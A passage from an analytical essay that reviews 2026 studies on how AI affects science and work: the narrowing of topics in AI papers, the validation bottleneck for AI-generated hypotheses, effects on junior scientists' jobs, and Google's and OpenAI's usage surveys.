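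To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, and calculated what they called the knowledge extent of each:

c = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper, n is the number of papers in the batch and c is the batch's centre. Knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six fields. AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics. Papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less than papers citing the same conventional paper. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that AI research crowds around popular topics instead of producing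 connected new fields.

This evidence does not fully support the title's claim that AI contracts science's focus. The comparison shows that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI papers replaced more varied work, and they made up less than one per cent of the total. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which may place them closer together even when their subjects differ. The research that built on each AI paper covered a range 3.46 per cent wider than the research that built on other papers.

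Hao and colleagues' explanation is more worrying than the 4.63 per cent. They found that AI research concentrates where data is abundant, and that a topic's original impact and funding priority made almost no difference. Griffin and colleagues had advised scientists to look for problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. That is good advice for a single project, but if everyone follows it, questions with little data will get less attention. The essay mentioned this risk, and Mateos-Garcia had worried about a similar narrowing within AI research itself. The essay's best answer is the data observatories, because they could create data where it is scarce. Hao and colleagues also concluded that AI should help scientists gather new kinds of data, not just analyse what they already have.

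Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* They compared over one million papers on measures of creativity that combine novelty with citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were relatively better at introducing new concepts.

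Both studies could be right, since many papers can each be unusual and still cluster in the same areas. But the creativity scores may overstate AI's effect, because combining machine learning with biology is itself unusual, at least at first, and AI papers attract more citations anyway.

The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI of limited ability encourages incremental research by making it easier to work in familiar areas. In these models, scientists turn to more novel questions only once AI is capable enough. Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data is older machine learning, so their results may be a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

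### The validation bottleneck

Those systems have made Griffin and colleagues' essay look cautious about LLM assistants. In 2024 they thought these assistants helped a little with a few tasks, such as literature reviews, and lacked the deeper reasoning of human scientists. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), on which Mateos-Garcia is not a named author, describes the AI agents that followed, which are LLM-based systems that plan their work, use tools and correct their own errors. In February 2026 an agent called Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in mathematics within a week.

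Another agent, Co-Scientist, took two days to suggest how some drug-resistant bacteria spread between species. Its first suggestion, that they acquire tails from viruses, matched an unpublished result that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out. Google DeepMind thinks the suggestion would have saved them years. It might have, but Penadés recognised the right answer because his team had already done the experiments, and anyone else would have had to test Co-Scientist's five hypotheses.

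This is the validation bottleneck, the delay when ideas come faster than anyone can check them. It is smallest in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof. In biology, someone still has to grow cells and run experiments on them. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used human liver cells to test five existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, two chosen by him and three by Co-Scientist. Neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better than an expert, but the result is a good reason to test more of its suggestions.

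None of the four proposals in the 2024 essay was mainly about laboratory capacity. Google DeepMind now wants governments to invest in experimental facilities and automated laboratories, which seems right. It also wants funders to give all scientists access to the best agents. Google makes such agents and would profit from this, but wide access would also let independent scientists test them.

More testing would not solve every problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, warned of a gap between science's output and its progress. Griffin and colleagues' starting point supports this concern, since the number of scientists grew sevenfold without a matching increase in progress. If the problem lies partly in how universities and funders reward researchers, tools that make papers easier to write could make it worse.

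### Jobs

Griffin and colleagues expected AI to increase demand for scientists, because cheaper research opens up new questions and the demand for science seems almost limitless. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the number of senior scientists fell much less. This does not show that AI eliminated any jobs, since computational projects may need fewer people anyway and smaller teams could mean more teams. But junior scientists have reason to be concerned, and Google DeepMind acknowledges their fear that institutions will spend money on AI instead of staff.

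Mateos-Garcia's public remarks on jobs are brief. In April 2023 he recommended a paper that treats skills as a network, in which people need general skills to learn specialist ones and to work with other specialists. He thought that studies of jobs' exposure to AI often neglected this. In February 2025 he praised an analysis of LinkedIn data from 2010 to 2023 and summed up its message as "what exposure taketh away, complementarities and productivity giveth." AI can take over some of a worker's tasks but make the others more valuable, and a firm that becomes more productive may hire more people. The data ended before today's agents existed, so the balance may have changed since. Estimates of what AI could do in a job are not enough to determine its effect on employment without evidence of how people use it.

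## Measuring how workers and scientists use AI

Google has some of that evidence in its records of how people use Gemini. In 2026 Mateos-Garcia worked on two studies of these records, one covering all kinds of work and the other science. The approach resembles his innovation mapping at Nesta, which also relied on data collected for another purpose. Unlike the games directories and research papers he used there, however, Google's logs are not public, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of them.

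### Gemini at work

Zanna Iscenko and Scott Strand of Google led the first study, the Activity, Task, Landscape and Adoption Study (ATLAS), and Mateos-Garcia was one of its 18 authors. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,653,926 interactions from two weeks in April 2026. The interactions came from the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google's search engine, and the Gemini API, which connects other companies' software to the model.

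An automated system sorted the interactions in three steps:

1. It removed personal details and separated work from other uses. Work made up only about 14 per cent of conversations in the app and AI Mode.
2. Gemini summarised each conversation, and a Google DeepMind tool grouped similar summaries together. The system discarded any group with fewer than ten users.
3. Gemini matched each group of work conversations to an occupation and a task on official American lists. The tasks come from O*NET, a database of what each job involves.

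The researchers tested the system on artificial conversations whose correct categories they knew, and asked people to judge its labels. The system did at least as well as human experts. But guessing someone's job from a conversation is uncertain, so the results are more reliable for broad groups of jobs than for individual occupations.

Gemini had at least 50 users in 68 per cent of occupations, and those occupations employ 88.4 per cent of American civilian workers. But in the median occupation where people used it at all, they used it for only 21 per cent of the job's tasks. In Axios' *Google* (2026), Strand described adoption as "very, very broad" but "very shallow".

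Strand also said that the average worker uses AI for 21 per cent of tasks, but the figure includes any task for which at least 25 people anywhere in the world have used Gemini. If 25 accountants ask about audits, auditing counts for the whole profession, so the typical accountant may use AI for far fewer tasks. The figure could also be too low, because many workers use other companies' models and a larger sample would push more tasks over the threshold.

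To measure how much of this use was automation, the researchers had Gemini assign one of five purposes to each group of conversations. One purpose was automation, which they defined as asking the AI to do the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. The others were drafting part of something, reviewing, developing ideas and looking things up. Automation accounted for less than 10 per cent of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, which requires judgement or creativity, but more than a quarter of those about routine cognitive work. Non-routine cognitive work made up about 65 per cent of all work interactions.

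These percentages depend heavily on how automation is defined. Asking Gemini to verify specific transactions for a tax return does not count as automating the task, because the return still has to be prepared. Each group of conversations also gets only one label, even if it has several purposes. For comparison, Iscenko and colleagues cite research by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which put automation at 45 per cent of conversations. But Anthropic used only two broad categories, automation and augmentation, and its customers may be different too.

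A bigger problem is that the researchers could not analyse the content of paid API requests, and they left out Google's coding agent and office software. A company that automates its invoices would probably use a paid service, so the sample misses some of the places where automation is most likely. The researchers acknowledged that business use may be under-represented. They also wrote that they had found no evidence that AI was about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, a convenient finding for Google, which sells AI to employers. But these data would be unlikely to contain such evidence even if it existed.

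Gemini conversations are concentrated in higher-paid occupations. Across the occupations with Gemini use, median earnings are $62,252 when weighted by number of workers and $82,919 when weighted by number of Gemini conversations. In experiments, AI often helps less experienced workers most, which could narrow pay gaps. But people and companies choose whether to adopt AI outside experiments, and Iscenko and colleagues warned that the benefits may go to those who are already ahead.

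ATLAS fits every work conversation into an existing official list of tasks, so it may miss new kinds of work that AI creates. Iscenko and colleagues listed detecting such work among their open questions. Official categories also caused problems when Mateos-Garcia was counting games companies.

### Three sources on scientists

Mateos-Garcia had a bigger role in the second study, which he led jointly with Mihai Codreanu, a research economist at Google, and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. The three contributed equally and listed their names alphabetically. Codreanu and Imas had also worked on ATLAS. Fifteen of the study's 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, and the other three are at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing.

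Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined three sources because each misses something. Publications and citations appear long after the research and often don't show whether anyone used AI. A company's logs are up to date, but they don't show what happens after the conversation ends. The researchers therefore used:

- the ATLAS sample of Gemini interactions
- an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models, with data on how often papers cite them
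- a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain

Gemini users don't state their profession, so the researchers had to identify which conversations were scientific. They first removed conversations about education or private life, then kept only the occupations where research is concentrated. Those occupations still include many people who are not scientists, so the researchers used a final classifier, based on OECD definitions of research, to identify the scientific work.

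They then matched all three sources to a list of scientific tasks that MIT FutureTech had drawn up for each research field, so that they could compare what scientists do with Gemini, what specialised models are for, and what scientists report in the survey. Without a common list, it would be hard to compare "data analysis" in a survey with a request to clean up a spreadsheet.

In the survey, 46.6 per cent of scientists used AI intensively, 30.6 per cent frequently, 15.5 per cent sometimes and 7.2 per cent rarely or never. The researchers recruited them through online panels, and Hall (2026) pointed out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may therefore be over-represented. The Gemini logs provide some support for heavy use among scientists, since scientific occupations account for a larger share of use than of employment, but they cannot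 confirm that nearly half of all scientists use AI every day.

The surveyed scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, which a study of chatbots alone would not show. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used LLMs for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data, with little overlap, and concluded that the two kinds of model are complements.

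A division of labour doesn't quite show that the two kinds of model are complements in the economic sense, where having one makes the other more useful. A scientist could use Gemini for emails and AlphaFold for proteins without either affecting the other. The conclusion is still plausible. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* describes agents that can run specialised models themselves, which would make those models useful to scientists who lack the skills to operate them.

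### Seven hours a week

On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and most of that time went back into research. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the savings checking what the AI produced, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter.

For a scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking, the calculation is:

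7 − (0.25 × 7) = 5.25 hours

Spending a quarter of seven saved hours would leave 5.25 hours, which is still a large gain. Spending a tenth would leave 6.3. The 46 per cent of those who saved time but spent more than a quarter of it would keep less than 5.25 hours out of every seven.

The seven-hour figure is uncertain because the scientists were estimating how long their work would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville made this objection to a similar study by OpenAI. He argued that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. A trial that gave some scientists AI tools and withheld them from others would be better evidence, especially if it measured finished research as well as hours.

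Google also profits if scientists believe that AI saves them time, but the researchers published unflattering results too. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the size of the "verification tax" surprised him. He doesn't expect it to disappear as models improve, because clinical trials, replication and expert judgement are part of the scientific method.

Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation, which in those fields can mean laboratory experiments.

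### More ideas than anyone can test

Google DeepMind described the validation bottleneck in July 2026, two months before the survey Mateos-Garcia co-led quantified it. The company drew on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, and thanked him for his insights and feedback.

About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and about a third did so in the physical sciences and engineering.

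Suppose a project takes six months of reading, planning and analysis, followed by six months of experiments. If AI halves the first part, the project takes nine months instead of twelve. Even if AI eliminated the first part, the project would still take six. Codreanu and colleagues therefore thought that AI's effect on science would depend on how scientific tasks fit together and on investment in whatever slows them down.

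The survey supports the idea of a validation bottleneck, but not overwhelmingly. Most scientists did not say that their bottleneck had moved downstream, and a quarter had a smaller backlog than before. That could be because AI also speeds up testing that scientists can do on a computer. A longer backlog might also have other causes, such as tighter laboratory budgets. The scientists were again recalling their own experience, so their answers may be inaccurate.

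How much the backlog matters also depends on whether the untested ideas are good. If most are poor, a growing backlog is no great loss, and building laboratories to clear it would waste money. Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble that the study did not assess their quality. He suspected that many were worth considering, since scientists had bothered to add them to the queue. This is reasonable, but plausible hypotheses now take very little effort to generate, so a place in the queue may be weaker evidence of quality than it used to be.

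More laboratory capacity would help in any case, since many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it pays for some independent scientists to test ideas from its agents. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that people can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

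Even mathematics may have this problem. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Aletheia agent, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. After a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians still have to understand it and decide what to do next.

### The pull towards safer questions

The survey gives some reason to worry about how scientists choose among hypotheses when they have too many. Most respondents said AI was broadening research agendas and raising ambitions, but nearly half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Codreanu's explanation is that AI makes it easier to find ideas from other disciplines, but the projects it speeds up most tend to be the obvious ones.

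This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. A much larger survey suggests that scientists' own preferences are part of the reason. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, James Evans (2026) had 6,749 researchers rate ideas that LLMs had generated from their own papers. They favoured ideas similar to their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new.

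The models also had limits. Older LLMs kept producing similar ideas. Newer ones that reason step by step ranged more widely, but none proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) without prompting. Evans also analysed 39 million papers and found that claims of this kind became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the decline, but the decline matters because science needs people to test whether popular ideas are wrong.

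Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help scientists choose what to test, for instance by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Evans found that LLMs' ratings agreed only weakly with those of expert scientists, though a model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. But such a model would probably also learn the scientists' preference for safe ideas, so a laboratory that relied on it might work through its backlog efficiently and still miss the hypotheses most worth testing.

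### OpenAI's scientists

OpenAI published its own study two months later. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and the company also surveyed 251 of them. All 1,819 had joined a programme that gives researchers free access to an advanced version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI knew they were scientists, whereas Google had to infer this from its users' conversations. But people who sign up for such a programme are already interested in AI, so the sample is probably even less typical than Google's panels.

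Reading and learning took up 28 per cent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). This is consistent with Google's finding that LLMs mostly help with general desk work. OpenAI's data contain nothing on AlphaFold or other specialised models, so they can't be used to test Google's claim about the division of labour. They also cover seven fields of natural science, engineering and computing, with no separate category for medicine or the social sciences.

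About 45 per cent of OpenAI's respondents said that having to check or correct answers limited ChatGPT's value. In Google's survey, 46 per cent of those who saved time spent over a quarter of it on checking. These figures are close but not directly comparable, because the first reflects opinions about usefulness and the second estimates of time. Liao and colleagues also measured behaviour directly, and found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. This measure misses checks made outside the chat, such as when a scientist tests an answer in the laboratory.

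The estimates of time saved are even harder to compare. OpenAI's respondents thought they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. If that applies only to tasks they do with AI, eight hours of such work would otherwise take about fifteen, and the saving of seven hours would match the other result. If it applies to all their research, the saving would be much bigger. Both figures are also users' own guesses.

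In OpenAI's survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The survey asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and say when they would expect it with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this measures expectations. Google's respondents described bottlenecks they had already met, so their answers are better evidence of what is happening in laboratories now.

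OpenAI's messages show more clearly where ideas come from. About 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. In 23 per cent of the messages about ideas, they asked it to propose research questions, and in most of the rest they brought their own question or idea. So at least some of the hypotheses in Google's backlog may have started with people, and AI may have made them easier to develop. Neither study traced individual ideas from the first conversation to an experiment. According to 许, Liao considers it an important open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers and what effect they then have.
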